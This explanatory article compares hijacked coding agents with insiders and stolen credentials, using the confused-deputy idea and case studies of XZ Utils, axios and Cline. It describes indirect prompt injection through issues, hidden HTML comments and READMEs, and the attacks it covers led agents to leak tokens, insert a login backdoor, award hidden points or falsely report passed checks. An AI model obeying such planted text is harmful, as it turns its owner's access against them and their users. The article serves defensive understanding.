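# Hijacked Coding Agents as Confused Deputies, Compared with Insiders and Stolen Credentials

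## What are the three threats, and how does a change enter a codebase?

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a software project's files and the discussion around them, and can edit files, run commands or propose changes. Some of what it reads comes from strangers, so an attacker can plant instructions in a bug report or a file, a technique called indirect prompt injection. An agent that acts on such instructions, using access its owner gave it, is a hijacked agent, and the result may be a code change the owner never wanted.

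Software organisations already knew of two other ways a harmful change can enter a codebase. An insider, meaning someone with legitimate access, can knowingly misuse that access. An outsider can also steal a password or other credential and act as its owner, which security teams call account compromise. The harmful code can be identical in all three cases. The cases differ in who holds the access, who intends the harm and what the attacker has to obtain, so defences built against the two older threats may or may not help against a hijacked coding agent.

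### From an edit to a running service

Software teams keep their code in a repository. GitHub, which hosts many of them, compares a repository to a project folder that also stores the revision history of every file in it. Anyone can read a public repository, but only people to whom the owner has granted write access can change it. Each change is recorded as a commit, an edit to one or more files that carries a unique identifier, its author's name and the time it was made.

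Developers on a team seldom edit the main version of the code directly. GitHub's *About pull requests* lists the usual steps. A developer creates a branch, a parallel copy of the code that they can edit without disturbing anyone else's work. They commit edits there and open a pull request, a proposal to bring the branch into the main version. Colleagues read the altered lines, comment, and approve or ask for changes, while automated tests run on the same code. Then someone merges the branch, and the change becomes part of the main version. An administrator can protect the main branch so that nobody can merge without an approving review and passing tests, but someone has to turn that setting on.

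Much of the rest is automated. A workflow is a process, defined in a file in the repository, that starts automatically when an event occurs, such as a new commit or pull request. Workflows run tests and sort bug reports, and on GitHub they can also deploy merged pull requests to production, the live system that customers use. On a project set up that way, the merge is the last step a person takes before the new code runs.

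Programs that connect to a repository usually present an access token, a string of characters that stands in for a password. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* warns owners to treat tokens like passwords, because whoever holds one can do whatever its owner can do, within the limits the owner set when creating it. GitHub also creates a new token at the start of each workflow job, which works only for the workflow's repository and expires when the job finishes.

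Anyone can open an issue on a public repository, even without write access. An issue is a bug report, question or suggestion with a discussion thread attached. For most of the history of these platforms, issues were only something for people to read.

### What a coding agent adds

GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes a typical example. A developer assigns an issue to the agent, which works in the background. It explores the code in a temporary environment, edits files on a branch, runs the tests and opens a pull request. A team can also have the agent start on a schedule or in response to an event, such as someone opening an issue. A person must merge the pull request, because the agent can neither approve nor merge one. The user who asked for the work cannot approve it either.

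Other agents have different jobs and sometimes broader permissions. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) sorts the agents on GitHub into those that label and sort new issues, those that review pull requests, those that run inside workflows and can execute commands, and those that write code on request. The paper reports that agents of every kind commonly hold a GitHub token, and that many start on events that any account can trigger. An issue-sorting agent that can run commands is as much of a security concern as one that writes features.

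A coding agent adds a new kind of reader to the path a change takes into a codebase. Human maintainers have always read text from strangers, but they would refuse a stranger who wrote "please also give my account access", because they know whose request it is and how much to trust it. The agent reads the same text while holding an access token, and it has no equally dependable way to track who is entitled to ask for what.

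### Instructions and data in one stream

The weakness comes from how language models receive their input. A model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (short fragments of words, unrelated to access tokens) and repeatedly produces a likely next token. When a coding agent works on an issue, the software around the model joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the relevant files and the issue into one sequence. The software can label the parts, but the labels are more text in the same sequence, and the model's response to them depends on training and probability.

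In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker never interacts with the system directly. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines it as embedded instructions gaining influence over an agent although their source has no legitimate authority to direct it. In the paper's notation, $G_u$ is the user's task, $X_e$ is the external content the agent may read while doing it, and $M_a \subset X_e$ is the part the attacker controls. An agent often cannot do $G_u$ without reading $X_e$, and $M_a$ comes with it.

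In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database engine never treats the data as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because inside the model there is no distinction between data and instructions to enforce, "only ever 'next token'". Training a model to prioritize its developer's instructions, or marking outside content as data, can make an attack harder. But David C thinks it very possible that nothing will ever stop such attacks completely, and proposes that designers treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase adapts "confused deputy", Norm Hardy's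 1988 name for a program that someone without authority leads into using its own authority. The argument is based on how current models work, and does not establish how often attacks succeed against any particular model.

Separating instructions from data is even harder in coding, because much of the legitimate data consists of requests, such as issues that tell somebody what to change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that these systems deliberately combine instructions and data in one context, and an agent that refused to take any direction from an issue would be of little use for fixing it. The agent has to act on the description of the fault while ignoring any request its owner would refuse, and both may be in ordinary English.

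### The three threats by four questions

Authority, in what follows, means whatever a person or program is able to do with the permissions it holds.

| | Insider | Account compromise | Hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the authority? | The insider, because the organisation granted it | The account's rightful owner | The agent, because its owner granted it |
| Who has the harmful intent? | The insider | The outsider using the credential | The person who planted the text |
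| What must the attacker obtain? | Nothing beyond the access that came with the job | A working password, session or token | A place to write that the agent will read |
| What ends the attack? | Withdrawing the person's access | Revoking the credential | Removing the text and keeping more of it from reaching the agent, or reducing what the agent can do |

The last row covers only further harm. Once merged, a bad change stays in the code until someone finds and removes it, no matter who loses access afterwards.

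A coding agent can also do damage without reading any text from an attacker, as agents did in incidents that AI laboratories disclosed in 2026. Such cases have no attacker to compare with the insider or the credential thief.

### One login check, three routes

Suppose a company runs a web service whose code sits in a public repository. The login check is a short function that looks up the account for a username and accepts the login only if the password matches. The harmful change adds one condition, which makes the function also accept any password for one account that the attacker controls. Real customers log in as before, and tests that try right and wrong passwords on ordinary accounts still pass.

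The insider route is the simplest. A developer on the team adds the condition to a branch, alongside some genuine tidying of the same file, and opens a pull request. The developer does this without using anyone else's password or bypassing any access controls. If the reviewer misses the extra line, somebody merges the branch and a workflow deploys it. When the company finds out, it removes the developer from the repository. Any personal access tokens the developer created for the repository then stop working, because GitHub ties those tokens to their owner's access.

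In the account-compromise version, the developer is innocent. An outsider has found the developer's access token, perhaps in an old script the developer shared, and uses it to push the same lines to a branch and open the pull request under the developer's name. The type of token determines what else the outsider can access. GitHub's older tokens give access to every repository the developer can access in their organisations, while the newer ones can be limited to a few chosen repositories. Revoking the token shuts the outsider out, unless they have already arranged another way in.

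The hijack needs no credential. An outsider opens an issue reporting, perhaps truthfully, that some customers cannot log in. Further down, the outsider asks for the extra condition in wording meant for the agent. A maintainer assigns the issue to the company's coding agent, which reads the code, repairs the reported fault, adds the condition, runs the tests and opens a pull request, using permissions the company gave it for this sort of work. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attacker in its threat model, an external user or minor contributor who can open issues, submit pull requests and post comments but cannot touch the workflow files or the repository's settings, protected branches or secrets. Anything the agent does as a result is done under the workflow's authority.

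This attacker is hard to stop because they hold nothing the company could revoke. Replacing the agent's token does little, since the next run gets a new token and reads the same issue. Deleting the issue stops the attack, but someone can open another from a different account.

Whether the planted text reaches the agent depends on how the team has set the agent up. Only users with write access can start GitHub's own agent. GitHub never shows it comments from anyone else, and removes any text that an issue's author has hidden in an HTML comment, which does not appear on the displayed page. Automations that start the agent on an event ignore events triggered by outsiders by default, but a team can change this. With these defaults, the attack in the example works only if a maintainer passes an outsider's issue to the agent without reading it closely. Many other agents have no such filter. Nakibly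 and Babo note that most agents receive the raw text of an issue, including the parts that GitHub never displays, so an agent may read text that the maintainer does not see.

All three versions of the login change go through the same review, if the branch requires one. The reviewer sees a small edit to a login function and has to notice one extra condition.

### The agent writes the change, or the agent leaks a key

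A hijack can reach the login check in two ways. The agent can write the harmful change itself, as in the example above. Alternatively, the planted text can make the agent disclose a credential it can read, such as an access token or a password stored for the workflow, which the attacker then uses to make the change by hand. GitHub lists both among the known risks of its own agent, which can push code and could leak sensitive information because of a malicious user's input.

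Attackers seem to prefer leaking secrets, judging by the best available count. Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments, most of them from 2026, for hidden text aimed at AI agents, and confirmed 43 attacks by hand. Nineteen tried to steal secrets from the agent's environment. Sixteen tried to make the agent do an unrelated task, and eleven of those were the same bait, which a single account posted in its own repositories to get agents to promote it. The remaining eight tried to make an agent report a false result, for example by having an issue-sorting agent say that an issue had passed a check. These numbers are small, count attempts whether or not they succeeded, and leave out attacks written in visible text.

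Only one of the 43 closely resembles the login example, though the attacker sought points instead of a login. It appeared in the repository of a small game bot whose owner has a coding agent build the features that players request. One player's request for a new command also contained a hidden instruction to award that player a million points whenever anyone used the command, and to keep this from reviewers. Nakibly and Babo remark that the attack needed only an agent that treats a user's request as a specification, not a technical exploit.

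Real examples of the leak are easier to find. In July 2026 someone filed what looked like an ordinary crash report on the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding tool. A comment invisible to human readers was meant to make the agent that the project uses to spot duplicate issues expose the workflow's access token. If this had worked, the agent would have leaked the token without writing any bad code.

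Once a leak succeeds, the attack is an account compromise in which the stolen credential belongs to a program. In the login example, the outsider would now push the extra condition personally, using the agent's token. What the attacker can do then depends on which credential leaked. The token that GitHub issues for a workflow job gives access to one repository and expires when the job ends, after at most six hours on GitHub's own machines. A personal access token stored for the workflow may have no expiry date. A leak can also be one step in a longer attack. Wang and colleagues mention the Cline case, where an injection through an issue enabled the release of an unauthorised software package. Revoking the stolen credential locks out the thief, but if the planted text is still there, the agent may leak the replacement too.

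The attacker can also be someone with legitimate access to the repository. Nakibly and Babo classify an attack by its victim, regardless of who wrote the text, and one of their cases shows why. A project's lead developer hid an instruction in its README, the introductory file that visitors and their agents read first, telling any AI model that read it to make a financial purchase. The developer had every right to edit that file, but the visitors' agents would have made the purchase using the visitors' authority and money.

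## In what sense is a hijacked coding agent a confused deputy?

The original confused deputy was a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run. In the late 1970s Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, lost its billing records when the compiler wrote a customer's debugging output over them. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which changes some inessential details of the story, argues that the trouble came from the way the operating system granted permissions, not from the code that wrote the output.

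### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare kept the compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Customers could run it and could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The staff also had the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to any file in its own directory.

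The billing file was in SYSX too. A customer who had no permission to write there learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler's licence allowed it to write there.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects each one. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but the programmers wrote the code before anyone had chosen that name, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler for each new one. The code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the staff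 added the licence.

Changing the operating system's rules worked no better. Each new permission opened holes in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke legitimate programs. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler "serves two masters". It had the permissions of the customer who ran it, and the licence added Tymshare's. The staff meant it to use the licence for statistics and the customer's permissions for debugging output, but it had no way to indicate to the operating system which of the two it was relying on. Tymshare then added a way for a program to "switch hats" and specify whose authority it was using, so a request to open the billing file on the customer's authority would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two hats, and things other than files needed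 protecting too. Hardy's own solution was the capability, a token that names a resource and grants access to it. A customer who could not write to the billing file would have had no such token to give the compiler.

Alan Karp (2022), in a message to a web standards mailing list, argues more generally that a confused deputy can arise whenever naming a resource is separate from having permission to use it. He retells the story with an online service that checks who the user is, but then reads and writes files with its own credential because it has no other. The service therefore needs permission for every file that any user might name. Many coding agents are in the same position. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) observes that inside an agent's working environment, naming a resource is often enough to act on it.

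### A coding agent in the compiler's place

In the login example, an outsider opens an issue to report a real fault and also asks for an extra condition that would let them log in with any password. Most of Hardy's story applies to this case.

| | Tymshare | The login check |
|---|---|---|
| The deputy | The compiler | The coding agent |
| Who lacks the authority | A customer who cannot write to the billing file | An outsider who cannot edit the company's code |
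| The deputy's own authority | The home files licence | The token and permissions the company gave the agent |
| Why it has that authority | To record usage statistics | To fix faults in the code |
| What the other party supplies | A file name | A request in ordinary English |
| What suffers | The billing records | The login function |

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a paper on how authority passes between programs, reduces Hardy's case to four conditions: the user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege as a result. The hijack clearly meets every condition except the request, which is less clear because the outsider need never contact the agent. The maintainer who assigns the issue makes the request, which includes the outsider's instructions.

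The outsider borrows the agent's write access to the company's own repository, and the resulting pull request looks like work a maintainer ordered. This is a real but modest gain while a person still has to merge the change. Anyone can usually submit a pull request to a public project, so the outsider could have proposed the extra condition openly. The case is closer to that of the billing file when planted text makes an agent disclose a stored password, because the outsider had no way to read the password.

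The biggest difference from Hardy's compiler is in what the attacker supplies. Hardy's customer supplied only a file name, which the compiler used at one known point to write debugging output, so the customer could do no more than overwrite a file in SYSX with that output. An attacker who writes an issue for a coding agent to read supplies a goal, and the agent then decides which files to open, what to change and which commands to run. This attacker can try to do anything the agent's tools allow.

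The company also can't simply forbid strangers from giving the agent a purpose, because bug reports exist to do that. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cooking assistant. If a user asks it to follow a recipe from a website, the assistant should obey the instruction "bake at 350°F" even though it comes from a stranger. The paper counts an instruction as indirect prompt injection only if it comes from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. By that rule, repairing the reported login fault is legitimate, but adding the extra condition is an attack.

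The rule depends on judging what serves the task, and Siu and colleagues apply it inconsistently. Their formal definition allows any outside instruction whose action serves the task. Yet they call it a violation when a recipe page tells the assistant which payment card to use, even though they grant that the purchase serves the task. An issue that presents the extra condition as part of the login repair would exploit the same uncertainty.

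Siu and colleagues also use "confused deputy" more narrowly, for cases where a logged-in user gets an agent to do something the user isn't allowed to do. For example, an employee might ask for everyone's salaries and get them because the agent can read the personnel database. By this definition, the login example involves an injection attack by an outsider but no confused deputy. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies the term to any agent that injected content turns to an attacker's goal ("The agent is authorized; the use is not intended") and lists token theft as a separate threat. The wider usage seems truer to Hardy, whose complaint was about whose authority the compiler used, regardless of whether the customer had logged in.

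Another mismatch affects the remedy. Tymshare's programmers knew which output belonged to whom, and the compiler lacked only a way to pass that information to the operating system. An agent may not have that information. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) argue in *Silent Egress* that a traditional deputy is unclear about which principal it serves, while an agent is unclear about what its principal intended. This fits the login example, where the maintainer said only "fix this issue" and the agent has to work out how much of the issue that covers.

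A coding agent can also be mistaken about who is making a request. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that coding agents check who wrote an issue comment and generally refuse to run a command from an untrusted user. The researchers still got three of them, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, to mistake an outsider's comment for a maintainer's. Letting an agent switch between different people's authority would not help if it could be wrong about whose authority a request called for.

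### Why the NCSC calls language models "inherently confusable"

Hardy believed the confused deputy problem could be solved. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), agrees that ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but argues that language models cannot be, because nothing inside them separates instructions from data. He objects to comparing prompt injection with SQL injection mainly because the comparison leads engineers to expect an equivalent of the database fix, and they may then build systems that are safe only if one exists.

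The expectation is natural because other attacks that pass data off as instructions have a similar fix. David C gives the example of processors that tag regions of memory by purpose and enforce those tags. Blocking known attack phrases is a poor substitute because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

David C's advice assumes that the weakness is permanent. He says designers should assume that planted text could make the agent do anything an attacker with direct access to its tools could do. They should limit those tools with software checks that don't use a language model, and keep logs that can reveal failed attempts. If the remaining risk is still too high, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job. He fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases, and a decade of breaches passed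 before safer defaults took hold.

He also passes on a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This is Hardy's change of hats, except that the surrounding software, not the model, makes the change. In the login example, an agent that had read the outsider's issue could comment or submit a pull request as a stranger would, but could not write to the company's repository. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that the rule's author admitted it would "massively limit" what agents can do.

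Experiments in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) give the premise some support. The researchers placed the same data-stealing command in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and varied the surrounding text that stated where the command came from. They used 212 versions of that text and sampled 1,000 attempts. The more the model's internal state resembled its state when reading the user's own words, the more likely the attack was to succeed. The model identified the source of the command by signals that anyone can forge.

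Although models are "inherently confusable," newer ones have become much harder to fool. Simon Willison, a developer who has followed prompt injection for years, describes a public challenge in which people sent an assistant about 6,000 emails trying to extract its secrets, and all of them failed. He also discusses a test that Anthropic, the maker of Claude Code, commissioned from an outside firm and published in August 2026. None of its 720 attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded against three of Anthropic's newest models, which ran in a mode where software decides whether to allow the agent's commands. Willison would like independent confirmation, and doubts that the mode could stop a malicious software package that the agent runs by following a project's instructions.

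None of this refutes David C, whose claim is about what could ever be guaranteed. A run of failed attacks is good evidence about those attacks, but a real attacker can keep writing new ones. For a company deciding whether to let an agent read public issues, it matters both that the chance that an attempt succeeds may now be very low and that nobody can show it is zero.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument, which would hold even for a model that perfectly separated instructions from data. In their example, an email requests a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. The danger is that this statement of fact may be false. An agent that ignores all such statements will refuse refunds that were approved, and one that accepts them all will pay refunds that were not. They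 argue informally that any fixed policy must therefore either let some attacks through or block some legitimate requests.

The argument depends on the agent being unable to check the claim, and an email assistant often can't. But a code repository records who approved what, so software around a coding agent could look up an approval alleged in an issue. Not every claim can be checked this way, such as whether customers really cannot log in, but coding agents are still better placed than the assistants in the paper.

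### Is it a deceived employee, a code injection, a Trojan horse or an insider?

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes prompt injection as social engineering, like phishing emails. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the company compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds and hears from people who may be lying. The employer does not expect the worker to see through every lie, so it caps the refunds and flags suspicious messages. If the comparison holds, attackers should move from crude commands to plausible stories, which is what OpenAI reports. Filters should also struggle, because spotting the attack becomes as hard as spotting a lie. The comparison also suggests a sensible remedy, which is to give the agent the limits a human in the same job would need.

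The label "confused deputy" misleads by implying that the agent would have behaved properly if nobody had lied to it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked an email assistant for a summary, which did not authorise it to send replies. They then showed it messages that falsely claimed the user had already authorised a reply, and neutral versions without that claim. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, replied to 54.0% of the messages with the false claim and 49.8% of the neutral ones, so the lie made little difference. A version trained to resist prompt injection did worse, replying to 85.1% of the neutral messages. Neither is a frontier model and neither was writing code, so the figures should not be applied to current coding agents. Still, both models showed poor judgement about the limits of a task, which training only to recognise lies would not address.

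Despite David C's objections, the code-injection description gets the attacker's position right. Someone with no access to a system writes into a field that the system will process, and the damage depends on what the processing program is allowed to do. The old advice to give that program few privileges still applies. But the description misleads defenders into looking for foreign commands inside the data. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested whether two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard detector could separate emails with false authorisation from neutral ones. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test was hard because they saw only the email and not what the user had authorised. A model also can't find hostile text by checking whether the text changed its behaviour, because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out, legitimate evidence changes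 behaviour too.

Hardy mentions Trojan horses as the companion problem to confused deputies. A Trojan horse is a program that does something useful while secretly doing something harmful with the permissions of whoever runs it. Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, give an example aimed at coding agents, a tool that checks a proposed code change as advertised but also deletes a system file. The concept rightly focuses attention on what a program does when it runs, since its description may be false. But the hijacked agent itself is not a Trojan horse, because nobody has tampered with it. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) models it as "honest but vulnerable", meaning that it does not intend to violate its user's goals but may mistake planted content for instructions. Checking the vendor's signature would find nothing wrong, and a freshly installed agent would be hijacked by the same issue.

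A hijacked coding agent is like a privileged insider in that its access is genuine, so login controls will detect nothing unusual. Narrow permissions and a second person to approve sensitive changes are sensible limits for both. But an insider means to do harm, so an organisation can look for grievances, deter people with the prospect of being caught, and end the threat by dismissing the culprit. A hijacked agent has no such motive, and may do a hundred tasks faithfully and go wrong only on the one that contains planted text. Replacing it with an identical agent would not make the company safer, because the culprit is whoever planted the text.

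"Confused deputy" has an advantage over all four because it places the fault in the relation between a request and the authority used to carry it out. It explains less well how the confusion arises, and social engineering is often a better guide to that.

### When the agent follows no planted instruction

Some attacks on coding agents contain no instruction to misbehave. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Code that he said worked 80% of the time. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, first treated it as a prompt injection. Three days later he accepted a reader's objection that the model had never followed a malicious instruction from the attacker's website. He now calls it "more of a confused environment attack". The agent took ordinary steps in an environment the attacker had prepared, and those steps ran the attacker's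 code. The objection implies that an agent is not a confused deputy if nobody asked it for anything.

Joos and Pradel built 340 test attacks from 85 harmful goals, delivering each goal in four ways: planted instructions, malicious tools, harmful scripts already on the machine, and repositories whose tests do damage when the agent runs them. Without supervision, 99.41% succeeded. Defences that check only the agent's prompt and tool calls are poorly suited to stopping a poisoned test, because a good agent should run the tests. Joos and Pradel's own defence examines programs' requests to the operating system, and it cut the success rate to 10.59%.

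The objection defines the term too narrowly, however. Hardy's compiler followed no malicious instruction either. It received a file name where it expected one and ran as usual. It was a confused deputy because it used its own authority for someone who lacked that authority, and only some of the environment attacks meet this test.

They pass when the agent chooses the harmful action because it has false information. *PIPES* (2026) studies attackers who control only one part of what a tool returns, such as the product details a merchant writes, and cannot change the user's request or the agent's instructions. *Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) extends Hardy's idea to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen and may press what appears to be one button but hit another. A coding version of the login attack might contain no request, only a false note, in a document the agent consults,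 that a certain account is exempt from the password check. The agent would then write the bad condition itself, using the company's permissions to benefit whoever wrote the note.

With a poisoned test, by contrast, the agent decides only to run the tests, and the attacker's code runs as part of them. The agent is in the position of Hardy's customer, who lends authority to a program by running it, and the test is the Trojan horse. The same attack would work on a human developer who ran the tests on the same machine, so it does not depend on the model's particular weakness with instructions.

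Some cases do not involve the model at all. Datadog Security Labs found that once a developer marks a repository as trusted, code in it can run before the developer sends the agent a first prompt. They demonstrated this with Codex and Claude Code, and neither route needed a response from the model or an approved command. The fault is in how the program that runs the model handles a trusted folder. Restricting what that program can reach would limit the damage, but training the model to be better at resisting malicious instructions would have no effect, since the attacker's code can run first.

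## How have the three threats played out in real cases?

In the earlier hypothetical login check example, the attackers had to get one bad line through a pull request. Real attackers sometimes have an easier route. Many projects distribute their software as packages, which users download as numbered releases from a registry such as npm, the main one for JavaScript. Publishing a release requires permission on the registry, which is separate from write access to the repository, and the release can differ from the code that reviewers saw. The insider at XZ Utils, the thieves who took over an axios maintainer's account and the attacker who targeted Cline all used a release to reach other people's machines.

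### An insider: XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that comes with most Linux systems. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, did nearly all the work on it. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small patch, then kept sending useful ones. In 2022, accounts with little other history complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and urged Collin to bring in another maintainer. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited his work and that the project was an unpaid hobby. He gave Jia Tan more and more responsibility, and by the spring of 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

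The attacker started with no access and earned it by being helpful for well over a year. Everything the attacker did after that used authority that Collin had knowingly granted.

In February 2024 Jia Tan added files to the XZ repository that looked like test data for the compression code but hid a backdoor. The downloadable archive of version 5.6.0, released on 24 February, contained a build instruction, absent from the repository, that extracted the hidden code and built it into the XZ library. On some Linux systems the SSH server, which administrators use to log in to a machine remotely, loads that library. The backdoor let whoever held a particular private key run commands on such a machine without a valid login. The extra condition in the login check would have done much the same for a single web service.

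Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor because SSH logins on a test system were using an odd amount of processor time and taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ and published his findings on 29 March 2024 on oss-security, a public mailing list. Linux distributions went back to older versions and GitHub disabled the repository. The bad releases had been out for five weeks by then, but they mostly reached testing and development editions of Linux, which few production servers run.

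In his message, Freund also considered whether Jia Tan might be the victim of a break-in. He thought this less likely, because the same person had spent weeks on mailing lists discussing supposed fixes for problems that the backdoor had caused. The malicious code could not settle the question, since a thief using Jia Tan's account could have published the same files.

Jia Tan doesn't quite fit the usual meaning of "insider". Most insiders get their access through a job and misuse it later, whereas Jia Tan seems to have sought access in order to misuse it. That is an inference from the pattern of events. Nobody has publicly identified who was behind the name, and it may have been several people.

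### A stolen account: axios

axios is a JavaScript library that programs use to send requests over the web. npm users download it more than 100 million times a week. Tafani-Dereeper (2026), in *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT*, compares its takeover in March 2026 with the XZ case, because in both the attackers went after a maintainer and left the code alone at first. The axios attackers needed far less of their target's trust. They had only to get one program onto his computer.

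*Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces lead maintainer Jason Saayman's account of how the attackers did it. About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as the founder of a real company contacted him. They invited him to a Slack workspace, a private group chat, with the company's branding and profiles for its supposed staff and for other open-source maintainers. They then scheduled a video meeting, apparently with several people on the call. During the meeting, he saw a message that something on his system was out of date. He installed what he took to be a missing part of the meeting software, but it was a remote access trojan, a program that lets someone else control the computer. The attackers used it to get the credentials for his npm account.

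Saayman had two-factor authentication switched on, and at first he could not explain how anyone had got past it. The trojan probably explains it, because someone who controls a computer on which the owner is already logged in may never have to pass the login check.

At 00:21 UTC on 31 March the attackers published axios 1.14.1 from his account. About forty minutes later they published a second bad version, for people still using the older 0.x series. The source code in 1.14.1 was identical to that of the previous release. The attackers had added only a dependency, a package that npm installs automatically alongside axios, and no axios code used it. Installing the dependency downloaded another remote access trojan onto the user's machine. npm accepted both versions because they came from Saayman's account.

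Outsiders noticed at around 01:00 and opened issues on the axios repository to warn other users. The attackers, who also controlled Saayman's GitHub account, deleted the warnings. A second maintainer, DigitalBrainJS, could not lock the attackers out because the stolen account had higher permissions. DigitalBrainJS told the community about the deleted issues, opened a pull request at 01:38 to mark the bad versions as deprecated, and contacted npm directly. npm removed the versions at 03:15, a little under three hours after the first one appeared, and revoked the tokens.

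The attackers' programming mistakes limited the harm. Tafani-Dereeper found that the Windows version of the trojan installed itself but never started taking commands. The Linux version crashed in the automated build systems where much npm software is installed, but only after it had sent out a list of files. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026), of Google's threat intelligence group, attribute the attack to UNC1069, a financially motivated group with links to North Korea.

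### A hijacked agent: Cline

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers run in their editor or from the command line. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up another agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to read and answer new issues on Cline's repository. In *Post-mortem*, the company's account of what followed, Rizwan (2026) says that any GitHub user could start this agent by opening an issue, and that the agent could run shell commands. Rizwan concludes that such a setup is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access."

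The maintainers let the agent read the GitHub repository and write to issues, but not push code. Security researcher Adnan Khan explains in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) why this was not enough. The title of each issue went straight into the agent's prompt, so an attacker could plant instructions there to try to make the agent run the attacker's code. That code could then alter files in the repository's cache, which GitHub keeps so that workflows don't have to download the same files on every run. Cline's nightly release workflow, which published a test version of the software, used the same cache and held the publishing credentials. When it ran the altered files, the attacker could collect those credentials.

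Anyone who stole the tokens for Cline's nightly test versions could send an update to every user. npm ties a token to a package, and Cline published its test versions and ordinary versions as the same package. The two marketplaces that distribute Cline's editor extension tie a token to a publisher, and Cline used the same publisher for both versions.

The agent therefore had much wider authority than its list of permissions showed. Although it had no permission to change Cline's code, it could affect what the release workflow ran, which nobody seems to have intended when setting it up.

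Khan reported the weakness privately on 1 January 2026 and followed up three times over the next five weeks without getting it fixed. On 9 February he published it. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. It replaced the tokens for the two marketplaces successfully, but somebody deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one working. Cline checked its work on npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one.

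The next day an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they had valid npm and marketplace credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on to Cline, which assured him on 11 February that it had replaced every publishing credential and that no old token still worked. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the leftover npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool.

The only change in the release was an instruction to also install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. Rizwan describes OpenClaw itself as harmless and the impact on users as low. An attacker could have used the same token to publish something like the axios trojan. According to reports collected in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, StepSecurity, which monitors npm, detected the release 14 minutes after it appeared. Cline took about eight hours to publish a clean version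 and revoke the correct token.

The post-mortem gives no download count. The usual figure of "approximately 4,000 downloads" comes from a blog post that LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes. Downloads are not the same as developer machines, because one person can download a package twice and automated systems download packages too. The figure may be an estimate from normal traffic rather than a count. The AI Incident Database's reports put Cline's normal traffic at around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in an average eight hours.

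### Did the planted instructions lead to the stolen token?

The start and end of the Cline attack are well established. Khan tested the weakness on a copy of the repository, and the agent ran his planted command in every attempt. The nightly release held the npm token, and an unauthorised person used that token on 17 February. Someone had also tried the attack on the real repository before Khan went public. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found from archived GitHub data that an unknown account opened an issue with planted instructions in its title on 28 January.

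What happened in between is an inference, because neither Rizwan nor Khan shows a log of the issue-reading agent obeying an attacker in Cline's own repository. Rizwan explains what an attacker "could" do with the weakness, then describes the use of the token without saying how the thief got it. Khan saw that several nightly releases had failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way that matched the traces left by a cache-tampering tool he had published, and he concludes that somebody had apparently tampered with the cache. He calls the agent "the most obvious path" to it, but says that the attacker's way in is unclear.

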